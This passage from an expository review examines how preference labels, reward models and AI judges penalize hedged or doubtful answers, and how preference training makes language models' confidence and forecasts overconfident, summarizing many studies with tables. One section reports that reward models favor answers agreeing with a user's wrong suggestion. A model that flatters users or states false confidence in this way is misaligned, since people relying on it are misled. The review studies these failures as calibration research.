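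Some participants read only the AI's original message, which was often vague. Others also read a precise description of the piece, with or without a hedge. In one hedged version, the researchers used the true answers to hedge about half of the wrong moves. In another, they hedged moves where the AI had reported high uncertainty. A fifth group read the original message and could also see the board. The last column below combines the two acceptance rates, counting a response as right if the participant accepted a correct move or did not accept a wrong one.

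| What participants saw | Perceived correctness (0–100) | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 78 | 79% | 78% | 42% |
| With description | 67 | 79% | 57% | 56% |
| With description and hedges on wrong moves | 56 | 74% | 36% | 67% |
| With description and hedges from the AI's own uncertainty | 62 | 60% | 50% | 54% |
| Original message and the board | 54 | 65% | 30% | 68% |

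Well-placed hedges made the AI seem less correct, which was closer to the truth, and helped people reject wrong moves. They worked about as well as seeing the board. But the improvement over the description alone was only just significant, and refusing every move would have been right 64% of the time. The hedged messages still had an advantage over refusing everything, because people could accept most of the correct moves.

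Hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty did not help, because on these moves its uncertainty was no better than chance at separating correct moves from incorrect ones. When the AI hedged a correct move this way, acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%. The hedges that did help relied on knowledge a deployed system wouldn't have, so the experiment shows only what accurate hedging could achieve.

In another experiment, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, had 192 people answer hard medical questions with AI help. Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the AI more. Showing an uncertainty score for the whole answer made them less confident in their own answers but did not make them agree with the AI more. Neither display reliably improved accuracy, possibly because the questions were so difficult.

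People can benefit from forecasts that are too cautious. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells in images were cancerous. They practiced with an AI system that was 94% accurate, then took a final test without it. One group saw the system's original probabilities, which were too close to 50% for its accuracy. A second group saw calibrated and therefore more extreme probabilities, and a third saw only yes-or-no answers.

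Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. The miscalibration part of their Brier scores fell from about 0.063 to 0.041, mainly because they gave fewer extreme answers. They improved at telling the cells apart about as much as the other groups did. Half of the cells were cancerous, so the cautious probabilities were closer than the calibrated ones to the base rate of 50%. They were shrunk too far, since the calibrated probabilities described the cells more accurately, but they helped because most novices started out overconfident. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), overconfident people who worked with an even more confident AI system became worse calibrated as their confidence moved toward the system's.

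### If people like hedged answers less

The puzzle experiment shows how preference labels could favor the less useful answer. The description without a hedge seemed more correct to participants than the one with a well-placed hedge, but it led them to make worse decisions. Participants didn't compare the two descriptions directly, so we don't know which they would have preferred. But if raters chose the unhedged answer 60% of the time, ideal training with a drift penalty of β = 0.1 would cut a model's hedging from half of its answers to fewer than 2%. The next section examines some evidence from Zhou and colleagues of such a bias against hedged text in real preference data.

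Raters would have trouble making an exception for useful hedges. People who read only the AI's original messages accepted wrong moves as often as correct ones, and raters who can't tell which moves are wrong can't reward the AI for hedging on them. Feedback collected after the outcome would distinguish wrong moves from correct ones.

The hedges that most reduce people's reliance on wrong answers may also be the ones they like least. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier study in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced this reliance more than the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." did. If people judge AI answers as Gaertig and Simmons's participants judged human advisers, preference training might remove "I'm not sure" but keep probabilities.

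Losing hedges does more harm the more informative they were. Removing the hedges based on GPT-4.1's own uncertainty would have done little harm in the puzzle task, since people decided about as well without them. The same dislike of hedging would do more harm with a model whose hedges marked the answers that were likely to be wrong.

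## What preference data, reward models and AI judges favor

Public datasets record raters' choices between answers, so we can check whether raters reject hedged answers more often than plain ones. We can also test the reward models that developers fit to these choices, and the language models they use as judges in place of people. All the tests here change an answer's wording or attach a confidence score to it. None changes how far a forecast is from the base rate, so a penalty on "I'm not sure" is only indirect evidence of a penalty on shrinkage.

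### Words of doubt in preference labels

Zhou and colleagues searched four preference datasets for expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure", and of certainty, such as "I'm confident". The datasets include web-researched answers, summaries, and conversations meant to be helpful and harmless. One has "Synthetic" in its title, so some of its labels may not come from people. Both kinds of expression were slightly more common in rejected texts than in chosen ones (5.02% compared with 4.47% for doubt, and 2.95% compared with 2.72% for certainty), and both differences were statistically significant.

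Raters seem to penalize doubt slightly and to mildly prefer answers that express no level of confidence. In direct comparisons, they chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than confident text. They chose plain text 9% more often than confident text. Confident phrases were not more common in the chosen texts, which suggests that raters did not reward certainty.

If 9% means a gap of nine percentage points, hedged text beat plain text about 45.5% of the time. With a drift penalty of β = 0.1, ideal training on even this small preference would cut a model's hedging from half of its answers to about 14%. But that assumes the hedges caused the gap, which a count of phrases can't show.

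The three gaps are not very consistent with one another. If raters preferred plain text to confident text by 9 points, and confident text to hedged text by 8, the Bradley–Terry formula would predict a gap of about 17 points between plain and hedged text, but the actual gap was 9. The three kinds of pairs come from different prompts, so something other than these phrases probably affects the choices.

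Raters may prefer confident answers because those answers are more often right. Zhou and colleagues also had nine language models answer multiple-choice exam questions, mostly with instructions to express their certainty. Answers with words of certainty were right 53% of the time, and answers with words of doubt 32% of the time. Suppose a rater ignores hedging, picks the right answer when only one of two is right, and otherwise chooses at random. At these accuracy rates, that rater would choose a hedged answer over a confident one about 40% of the time. Real raters can't always tell which answer is right, and many prompts in preference data have no single right answer. Still, a preference for correct answers could by itself produce a gap as large as the one in the labels.

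Refusals could also contribute. The second most common expression of doubt in the models' exam answers was "I cannot provide a definitive answer", and a rater who rejects an answer containing it may simply want an answer. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method for finding the features that predict raters' choices without specifying them in advance. It found that users of LMArena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, tend to vote against refusals. It also found that preferences differ between datasets. Reddit users liked jokes and informality, for example, while the raters in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset disliked them. A figure pooled from four datasets may therefore average quite different attitudes to doubt.

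Length could bias the count the other way. Longer texts have more chances to contain a phrase of either kind, so if raters favor long answers, both kinds should be more common in the chosen texts. The true penalty on doubt would then be larger than the count shows.

A gap this small could also come from the way raters were asked. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many labels do not record stable preferences, because people often form an opinion on the spot, based on the wording or order of what they see. In one analysis, leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Raters' choices are probably steadier than these harm judgments when responses differ clearly in quality. But statistical significance rules out only chance, so a half-point difference in how often a phrase appears could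 easily reflect a regular feature of the rating task.

### Tone and correctness in human ratings

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, came closer to separating tone from correctness. They instructed five language models to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive, and hid these instructions from the raters. One group of raters scored the answers' overall quality, a second marked errors, and a third scored assertiveness. The researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

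The raters missed many factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in answers written with no instruction about tone, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. Factual errors, at least, do not fully explain why the raters disliked caution.

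The raters may have formed a general impression of each answer and then judged its details to match. In another test, Hosking and colleagues paired some questions with answers written for different questions. Raters marked these answers as less factual, even though they were told to judge facts independently of the question. A doubtful tone could lower an answer's rating in the same way.

Assertiveness had a 0.68 correlation with overall quality, but Hosking and colleagues note that they can't tell which caused the other. The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and an earlier part of the study had found that refusals lowered quality scores more than any other kind of error. One commercial model, Command 52B, received quality scores similar to those of other models even though its answers were less assertive.

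People who have the correct answer in front of them seem to pay little attention to tone. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), nine people judged answers to 100 factual questions against reference answers. Three saw plain answers, three saw the same answers with words of certainty added, and three saw them with words of doubt. Their verdicts were right 87.3%, 87.3% and 87.0% of the time, respectively. An experiment this small could have missed a penalty of a few points, but it gives no sign of a large one. Raters of forecasts have no reference answer, so they have more reason to judge by tone, as Hosking's raters did.

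### Reward models and attached confidence

Zhou and colleagues also tested a reward model trained on the same four datasets by OpenAssistant, an open-source project. They used it to score replies to questions such as "What is the capital of Mauritania?" The replies contained only opening words, such as "I think it's", without naming a city. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86.

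Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.9-point gap between plain and doubtful openings implies that raters would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time, and the 3.2-point gap between plain and confident openings implies 96%. People in Zhou's reliance experiment relied on confident openings slightly more often than on plain ones, so the reward model's lower scores for confident openings don't match how much people trust them. The reward model scores plain openings highest and doubtful ones lowest, which is the same order as in the labels.

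Numerical confidence scores are closer to forecasts than such phrases are. Leng and colleagues took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model should score a "chosen" answer above a "rejected" one. They added an instruction to state confidence from 0 to 10, then attached random scores to the answers, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). The reward models tended to score the high-confidence copy of an answer above the low-confidence copy, for both chosen and rejected answers. When the chosen answer had low confidence and the rejected answer had high confidence, the models ranked the rejected answer first much more often than before.

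A good judge should favor high confidence when an answer is correct and low confidence when it is wrong. Leng and colleagues point out that preference datasets rarely contain confidence scores, so the reward models probably did not learn their preference for high confidence from raters comparing such scores. They may have generalized from confident wording, or treated "Confidence: 9" as a grade for quality. A reward model's response to forecast probabilities could likewise be a generalization from training data that contains few forecasts.

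Leng's test doesn't show whether the models favor confidence or just high numbers, and the same ambiguity applies to people's greater trust in higher probabilities. Either preference would favor 80% for the bill, but on the bankruptcy a preference for confidence would favor 7%, while a preference for high numbers would favor the higher forecast. This ambiguity may matter in practice. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that some reward models favored particular numbers, so they replaced Leng's scale with "low", "medium" and "high".

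On this simpler scale, Fein and colleagues checked whether reward models favored higher confidence on the questions they could answer correctly. The correlation was close to zero for the OpenAssistant model and ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 for four newer ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. Even the best model's preference for confidence was only loosely related to whether it could answer the question correctly.

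### Reward models and hedged answers

In their main test of hedging, Fein and colleagues compared answers that began "The answer is" with the same answers beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". They tested the OpenAssistant model and the four newer ones, including Skywork's Llama-based model, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The questions came from four datasets covering school mathematics, academic subjects, general knowledge and various kinds of reasoning.

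Fein and colleagues argue that a reward model that can tell correct answers from wrong ones should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. Preferring the direct correct answer to the hedged one is reasonable, because "Nouakchott" is a more useful answer to someone who asks for the capital of Mauritania than "I'm not sure, maybe Nouakchott". A rater who makes that choice may not be biased against uncertainty. A preference for a direct wrong answer over a hedged one is better evidence of a bias, whether the hedged answer is correct or wrong.

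The table's first column shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when Fein and colleagues hedged the correct answer but not the wrong one. The other two columns show averages across the four datasets, weighted equally.

| Reward model | Drop in accuracy | Hedged correct answer beats direct wrong one | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (2023) | 9.4 | 40% | 34% |
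| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 | 28% | 5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23.1 | 53% | 13% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 22.6 | 52% | 26% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 27.1 | 46% | 5% |

The average drop was 22.6 points. In the last column, an ideal model would score 100% and one that ignored hedges about 50%, but every model scored well below that. On the mathematics questions, the leading Skywork model chose a hedged correct answer over a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time. It also preferred the direct version of the correct answer to the hedged version every time, whether or not it could otherwise tell that answer from a wrong one.

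The one exception was AllenAI's model on a set of general-knowledge questions with plausible wrong answers, where it scored the hedged wrong answer above the direct one 63% of the time. It scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged version 85% of the time when it could identify the correct answer, but only 24% of the time when it couldn't. So a reward model can favor hedges on the questions where it is least reliable, though this model didn't do so on the other three datasets.

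When a reward model has little information about whether an answer is correct, it could be reasonable for it to score hedged answers lower, because hedged answers were wrong more often in Zhou's exam data. Fein and colleagues added the same hedge to right and wrong answers, so the hedge gave no information about correctness. Their results therefore show what happens when a model relies on wording instead of correctness, but such a model may do less harm on ordinary answers, where hedges carry some information.

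Saying "I'm not entirely sure" makes an answer to a simple sum worse, but a good forecast, such as one about a June vote, usually has to express uncertainty. None of the four datasets includes questions about future events, so we don't know whether reward models score uncertainty differently in forecasts.

Fein and colleagues also found that reward models respond to length, which could affect shrunk forecasts even if the models had no preference about probabilities. A forecaster who explains why a bill's advantages matter less than the base rate usually needs more words. The OpenAssistant model strongly favored long answers, but the four newer models favored short ones. When Fein and colleagues expanded correct solutions to mathematics problems from about 170 words to about 480, AllenAI's model chose them over wrong answers 56% of the time, down from 81%. The extra words only repeated or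 elaborated the solution, so a useful sentence about the base rate might be penalized less.

Reward models also tend to favor answers that agree with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a message in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The models then favored the user's answer between 24% and 63% of the time. If a user writes "this bill looks certain to pass", a reward model might similarly score a forecast of 80% above one of 60% because 80% is closer to the user's opinion. That would penalize shrinkage when users neglect base rates, but favor it when users start out too skeptical.

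### AI judges

A language model acting as a judge either gives a verdict on an answer in words or picks the better of two. The 2024 study that tested nine people also tested five such judges on a benchmark called EMBER. In one part, the researchers added common expressions of certainty or doubt to 2,000 answers to factual questions and gave the judges a reference answer for each. In the other, each judge chose between a correct and an incorrect response to each of 823 instructions. The first two columns of figures below give the share of correct answers, originally written by GPT-4, that each judge accepted. The last two give the share of pairs in which it picked the correct response.

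| Judge | Plain answer accepted | Same answer with doubt accepted | Correct response picked, both plain | Correct response picked, only it hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

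Most judges also accepted fewer correct answers when they contained words of certainty, but the effect was usually smaller. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell by 1.5 points for words of certainty, compared with 19 for words of doubt. As in the human labels, the judges generally preferred plain answers most and hedged ones least. The main exception was GPT-4 Turbo, which accepted slightly more of the hedged answers.

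Most judges were also stricter toward wrong answers that expressed doubt. Llama 3 8B correctly rejected 47% of GPT-4's wrong answers when they were plain and 87% when they were hedged. Hedging made it more accurate on wrong answers and less accurate on correct ones because it treated doubt as a sign of error.

Some of the hedges were odd enough to deserve a penalty. One response begins with "I'm not sure" and then correctly gives 53 as the first prime number above 50. A judge looking for the better response could reasonably object to that hedge, but these judges only had to pick the correct response. Other responses contained phrases such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which a judge could take for a refusal even though an answer followed.

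Hedging affected the judgment most when neither response was clearly more correct. In another test, Llama 3 70B compared responses from a stronger and a weaker GPT model, where both, one or neither could be correct. It preferred the stronger model's response 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added expressions of doubt to that response. This 36-point drop is more than twice the 16.5-point drop for the same judge in the table. Comparing forecasts is likely to resemble this harder test, because two answers about a June vote often give similar reasons and nobody yet knows which is closer to the truth.

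Larger judges were generally less sensitive to wording than smaller ones. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so current judges may be less sensitive still. But newer isn't necessarily better, since all four of the newer models among Fein's reward models penalized hedging more than the OpenAssistant model from 2023.

### Do reward models exaggerate a weak human preference?

These figures measure different things, so the human penalty can't be compared directly with the other results, though it looks small next to some of them. A reward model that took off a hundredth of a point for hedging would still score the direct copy of an answer above the hedged copy every time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap would correspond to an almost even split among raters. So when Leng and Fein compared copies of the same answer, a win rate near 100% could reflect either a strong preference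 or a very weak but consistent one.

The drop in accuracy is better evidence of how strong the penalty is. A hedge can turn a right choice into a wrong one only if it lowers the correct answer's score by more than that answer's lead. Accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average, so this happened in more than a fifth of Fein's comparisons. For the same reason, GPT-4o's results suggest that it is more sensitive to doubt than people are. Words of doubt lowered its accuracy by about 10 percentage points across all 2,000 answers, right and wrong together, while the accuracy of the nine people fell by 0.3 points on a sample of 100.

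The OpenAssistant reward model allows the closest comparison with human raters, because Zhou and colleagues examined both the model and its training labels. If hedged text wins 45.5% of comparisons with plain text, the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a disadvantage of 0.18 points. The reward model's gap between plain and doubtful openings is 5.9 points, more than 30 times as large.

That ratio probably overstates the exaggeration. In the labels, the hedge is often one phrase in a long text, but in the reward-model test the replies consisted only of opening words. Fein and colleagues tested the same model on complete sentences. It chose hedged correct answers over direct wrong ones 40% of the time, 9.4 points less than when the correct answers were direct. In that test, the model was hardly better than chance at recognizing correct answers, so its choices depended largely on wording. The 40%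 win rate is lower than the 45.5% in the labels, but not drastically.

A reward model may exaggerate the penalty on hedging because phrases of doubt are much easier to recognize than factual errors. If hedged answers lose more often in the training data because more of them are wrong, the model can learn to penalize the phrases themselves, even in correct answers. Consistent with this, Fein and colleagues found that hedging corresponds roughly to a single direction in a reward model's internal activity, which makes the penalty fairly easy to reduce (a later section covers such repairs).

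The newer reward models penalize doubt more, but we can't tell whether they exaggerate their raters' preferences without the same kind of count for their own training labels. Some of those labels may come from AI judges like GPT-4o, and a reward model could learn a strong penalty on doubt from them rather than from human raters. To separate these causes, researchers could take pairs of answers that differ only in a hedge and show them to human raters, an AI judge, and reward models trained on the choices of each.

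## Calibration measured before and after preference training

A reward model's bias against expressed doubt matters only if it changes the language model trained on its scores. Researchers have looked for such changes by measuring calibration at different stages of training, nearly always on questions with known answers. Some measure the probability a model assigns to its answer, and others measure the confidence it states.

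### Answer probability and stated confidence

A language model computes a probability for every possible next word. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and treat the highest as the model's confidence. Open questions are harder because the same answer can be worded in different ways, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Some researchers average the probabilities of the words in the answer, and others ask the question many times and count how often the model gives the same answer. Stated confidence is what the model writes when asked how sure it is, such as "8 out of 10".

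A model's stated confidence and the probability it assigns to its answer can change separately, because the stated number is also generated text. A model can assign 99% probability to "B" and then write "Confidence: 6". Training that rewards "Confidence: 9" over "Confidence: 6" raises the stated number without changing the probability of "B". That probability rises, with no change in the stated number, when training makes the model choose "B" more consistently.

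When a model writes that a bill has a 60% chance of passing, the forecast is the probability it states. The model's probability of writing "60%" measures only how consistently it gives that answer. Stated confidence is therefore closer to forecasting, although most before-and-after studies measure answer probabilities.

### Early findings

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that models could judge fairly well whether their own answers were true. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) showed that the model's calibration got worse after post-training, which covers everything developers do to a base model. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) cites both works for the idea that RLHF can make a model miscalibrated by "collapsing" its range of possible answers.

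Few developers have since published calibration results from both before and after preference training. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. The later evidence comes mostly from small models whose developers release both the base version and the finished one.

Tian and colleagues (2023) asked RLHF-trained models to state their confidence and found that the stated numbers were better calibrated than the models' answer probabilities. This suggests that a model can keep useful information about its uncertainty even after its answer probabilities have become too extreme.

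Zhou and colleagues compared the wording of a base GPT-3 model, an instruction-tuned one and one trained with RLHF. The first two expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the RLHF model expressed certainty more often. The base and chat versions of Llama 2 differed in the same way, although the chat version had received both instruction tuning and RLHF. A more accurate model should express certainty more often, so the change in wording does not by itself show that calibration got worse.

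### Base models and finished models

Three larger studies compared base models with their finished versions. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) tested seven pairs on MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six pairs on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five pairs on 22,267 factual questions without answer options. All three measured answer probabilities, and ECE rose in every pair. The table shows the smallest and largest rise in each study.

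| Study | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.7% | 28.1% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Hu and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.421 |
| Huang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% | 45.6% | 0.018 | 0.262 |
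| Huang and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | 45.9% | 37.9% | 0.042 | 0.400 |

If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. If this was true of the finished Gemma 3 4B on MMLU-Pro, its average confidence was about 94%, while it got 30% of the answers right. On another hard exam, Hu and colleagues found that average confidence was over 90% for finished Gemma models and about 40% for the base models. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) also found, in three pairs of models, that confidence rose, accuracy changed little, and calibration got worse.

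ECE alone can mislead, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also reported Brier scores, which worsened from an average of 0.153 to 0.232. The finished models assigned worse probabilities to their answers, even though their accuracy rose by almost five percentage points.

Huang and colleagues report that ECE rose from 0.017 to 0.264 in one model, Mistral-Nemo 12B, but their exact figures are less dependable. Their main results show accuracy falling by about 8 to 11 points in all five pairs, while their breakdown by dataset shows it rising in four of them. ECE rises sharply in both sets of results, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

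Stated confidence was also less well calibrated in finished models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models four answer options one at a time and asked for the percentage chance that each was correct. The average ECE was 0.39 for base models and 0.61 for finished ones. Three of every four options were wrong, so a model that gave every option full confidence would score 0.75. These results may reflect a tendency to agree with whatever answer is shown, and they don't contradict Tian's finding about models' confidence in answers they chose themselves.

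None of these comparisons isolates preference training from the other stages of post-training, and Hu and colleagues use the term "instruction tuning" for all of them.

### Isolating the preference step

A fairer test compares the same model immediately before and after preference training. Tülu 3, which is based on Llama 3.1 8B, has a public version from each stage. Huang and colleagues counted each version's confident answers, those whose words had an average probability of at least 95%.

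| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| After instruction tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| After preference training (DPO) | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| After training with automatic checks | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Preference training accounted for 46% of the total increase in confident errors, automatic checks for 29% and instruction tuning for 25%. Attributing the whole increase between the first and last rows to preference training would more than double its actual share.

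The 95% threshold applies to the average probability per token (a word or fragment of a word). A three-token answer at the threshold has an overall probability of about 86%, so a 12% error rate among such answers doesn't prove overconfidence. The tripling of the error rate is better evidence that confidence rose faster than accuracy.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, avoided this problem by sampling 50 answers to each question and grouping them by meaning. A model's confidence was the share of samples that gave its most common answer. They compared a base version of Mistral 7B, an instruction-tuned version, and a version that had also been through DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. In the wider study, base models, even very small ones, were nearly always well calibrated when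 they answered in a word or a sentence.

Huang and colleagues also varied the amount of preference training. They ran DPO on a version of Mistral 7B that could already follow instructions, using 3,000 pairs from a dataset of AI-generated preferences. The number of confident errors barely changed after one pass through the data, from 1,615 to 1,630, but reached 2,409 after eight. Between the first pass and the tenth, ECE rose from 0.282 to 0.410 and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. Because only the amount of training changed, this is strong evidence that DPO can cause overconfidence, though ten passes was a stress test. A similar experiment on Qwen3 8B did not produce the same runaway growth in the model's preference for its top answer.

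The results for stated confidence are different. Leng and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on six sets of questions, ranging from school mathematics to professional knowledge. They tested Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF, and Mistral 7B before and after both RLHF and DPO. The models either answered directly or reasoned step by step. The table averages the results over the six sets.

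| Model and training | Answers | ECE before | ECE after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, RLHF | Direct | 0.43 | 0.41 | 51% | 54% |
| Llama 3 8B, RLHF | Step by step | 0.35 | 0.30 | 58% | 64% |
| Llama 3 8B, RLHF with confidence requests | Direct | 0.43 | 0.46 | 51% | 54% |
| Llama 3 8B, RLHF with confidence requests | Step by step | 0.35 | 0.35 | 58% | 64% |
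| Mistral 7B, RLHF | Direct | 0.40 | 0.40 | 55% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | Direct | 0.40 | 0.40 | 55% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | Step by step | 0.34 | 0.33 | 62% | 64% |

Leng and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF worsens calibration, but for Llama 3 8B, expected calibration error (ECE) fell in 9 of 12 comparisons. They found that confidence scores became more concentrated at the high end, but accuracy also rose, and the models had little room to become more confident. If the models were overconfident throughout, Llama's average confidence in its direct answers rose only from about 94% to 95%.

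The rows with confidence requests are more revealing because the reward model's preference for high scores could affect training. A quarter of the single-turn training prompts in this version asked for a confidence score, whereas no training prompt in ordinary RLHF did. By the same calculation, Llama's average confidence in its direct answers rose to nearly 100%. Its scores, already weak at telling right answers from wrong ones, became almost useless for doing so. The effect on Mistral 7B was smaller.

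This is the best evidence so far that a biased reward model can raise stated probabilities. It also suggests that the effect is much weaker when the training answers contain no probabilities. The effect of preference training on forecasts may therefore depend on how many training answers include one.

### Other causes of overconfidence

Answer probabilities can become too extreme even if nobody prefers a confident tone. Suppose that on a large group of questions, a model's first-choice answer is right 70% of the time and its second choice 30% of the time. If the model gives each answer that often, it is perfectly calibrated. If each correct answer scores one point, the model averages 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points, but it could average 0.7 by always giving its first choice. Ideal training with a drift penalty of β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the first choice by about 55, raising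 its probability from 70% to 99%.

Base models don't have this incentive. Their training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the text that came next, which is a proper scoring rule. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that a model that is 70% confident and 60% accurate could improve its score by lowering its confidence, so this training tends to remove the error. Training for reward doesn't tend to remove it, although their theory allows that the resulting model could still be calibrated.

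Experiments without human preferences support this explanation. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained one model on the same tasks in three ways. Training on examples of correct answers reduced its average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034. Reinforcement learning and DPO both made its confidence less reliable, even though the DPO data only paired correct answers with wrong or empty ones. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with rewards for correctness improved accuracy but left models overconfident, while training on examples gave much better calibration. In that study, the base models' sampled answers already had very high probabilities, so reinforcement learning had no better-calibrated answers to reward.

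Confident errors quadrupled during Tülu's instruction tuning, so training on examples can harm calibration. Xie and colleagues trained their model on the same kinds of questions they later tested it on, which probably helped its calibration.

DPO has a further problem when each pair of answers has only one recorded verdict, because the data then look unanimous even if other raters would have disagreed. Huang and colleagues prove that widening the gap between the two answers' scores always lowers the DPO loss. This would explain why repeated passes did so much more damage than the first.

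The chat format, which marks some text as the user's and some as the model's, is another possible cause. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested finished models with and without it. Post-training raised ECE by 13.1 percentage points without the format, and adding the format raised it by another 2.7. They also showed models the same answer either as the user's or as the model's own. Confidence was on average 16 to 27 points higher, depending on how they measured it, when the answer appeared to be the model's own.

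The format mattered more in Huang's study than in Sanz-Guerrero's. Adding it accounted for 49% of the increase in confident errors for Mistral 7B, 66% for Qwen3 8B and 85% for Llama 3 8B. Huang and colleagues still attribute most of the increase to changes in the models themselves. But their prompts for base models included two worked examples, which the unformatted prompts for finished models lacked, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the format from changes in the models. A small change in average confidence can also greatly change the number of answers above 95%, which may partly explain why the two studies disagree.

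Kalai and colleagues (2025) blame the way developers test models. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe the argument, most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model with even a 10% chance of being right should guess. This scoring could discourage refusals and verbal hedges at any stage of training. But it doesn't reward writing 80% instead of 60%, because a benchmark that counts only correct answers scores both forecasts the same.

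These causes can all operate together. Reward maximization, which includes preference training, is a good explanation for the rise in answer probabilities. But it doesn't explain why Llama's stated confidence rose so much further when its training prompts asked for a score. The reward model's bias toward high numbers is the more likely cause of that.

### Why facts are not forecasts

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish uncertainty that comes from a model's lack of knowledge, which more training can reduce, from uncertainty that more training cannot reduce. Tests of factual knowledge mostly measure the first kind. A model can know the capital of Mauritania, for example, and the right probability for its answer may then be close to 100%. A forecast usually involves both kinds, because nobody in January can know the result of a close vote in June. A model that is overconfident about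 facts might still recognize that a vote is hard to predict.

Overconfidence also differs from too little shrinkage. In the bankruptcy example, favoring extreme probabilities and failing to shrink toward the base rate pushed the forecast in opposite directions. A factual exam cannot separate these errors because it measures only whether the model's confidence in its answers exceeds its accuracy.

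Sharpening can make written forecasts less extreme. Suppose a model writes "60%" in six out of ten attempts at the same question and "80%" in the other four, for an average of 68%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, the average falls to 60%. But if researchers instead use the probability that the model's next word is "yes" as the forecast, the same kind of sharpening moves 60% toward 100%. Results for the two kinds of forecast may therefore be opposite.

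Even on questions with known answers, models can be overconfident or underconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues found that, when reasoning step by step, finished models were underconfident on school mathematics and overconfident on harder problems, while base models were underconfident on both. On school mathematics, the base models' most common answer was nearly always right, but many of their attempts gave a different one. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, note that a correction for overconfidence fitted to one dataset often fails on another. If corrections don't carry over between datasets, we can't use a model's overconfidence about trivia to estimate how far its forecasts are from the right probabilities, or even whether they are overconfident or underconfident.

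## Are language models' forecasts too extreme or too cautious?

Two reports from late 2025 conflict on whether language models' forecasts are too extreme or too cautious. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (*AIA Forecaster*, 2025) found that models hedge toward 50%, while Nel (*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, 2025) found systematic overconfidence in five leading models. Alur and colleagues call RLHF the likely source of the hedging. Nel suggests that RLHF leads to overconfidence because raters reward answers that sound confident. Neither report compares a model before and after preference training, so both explanations are guesses.

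### A forecasting system that hedges

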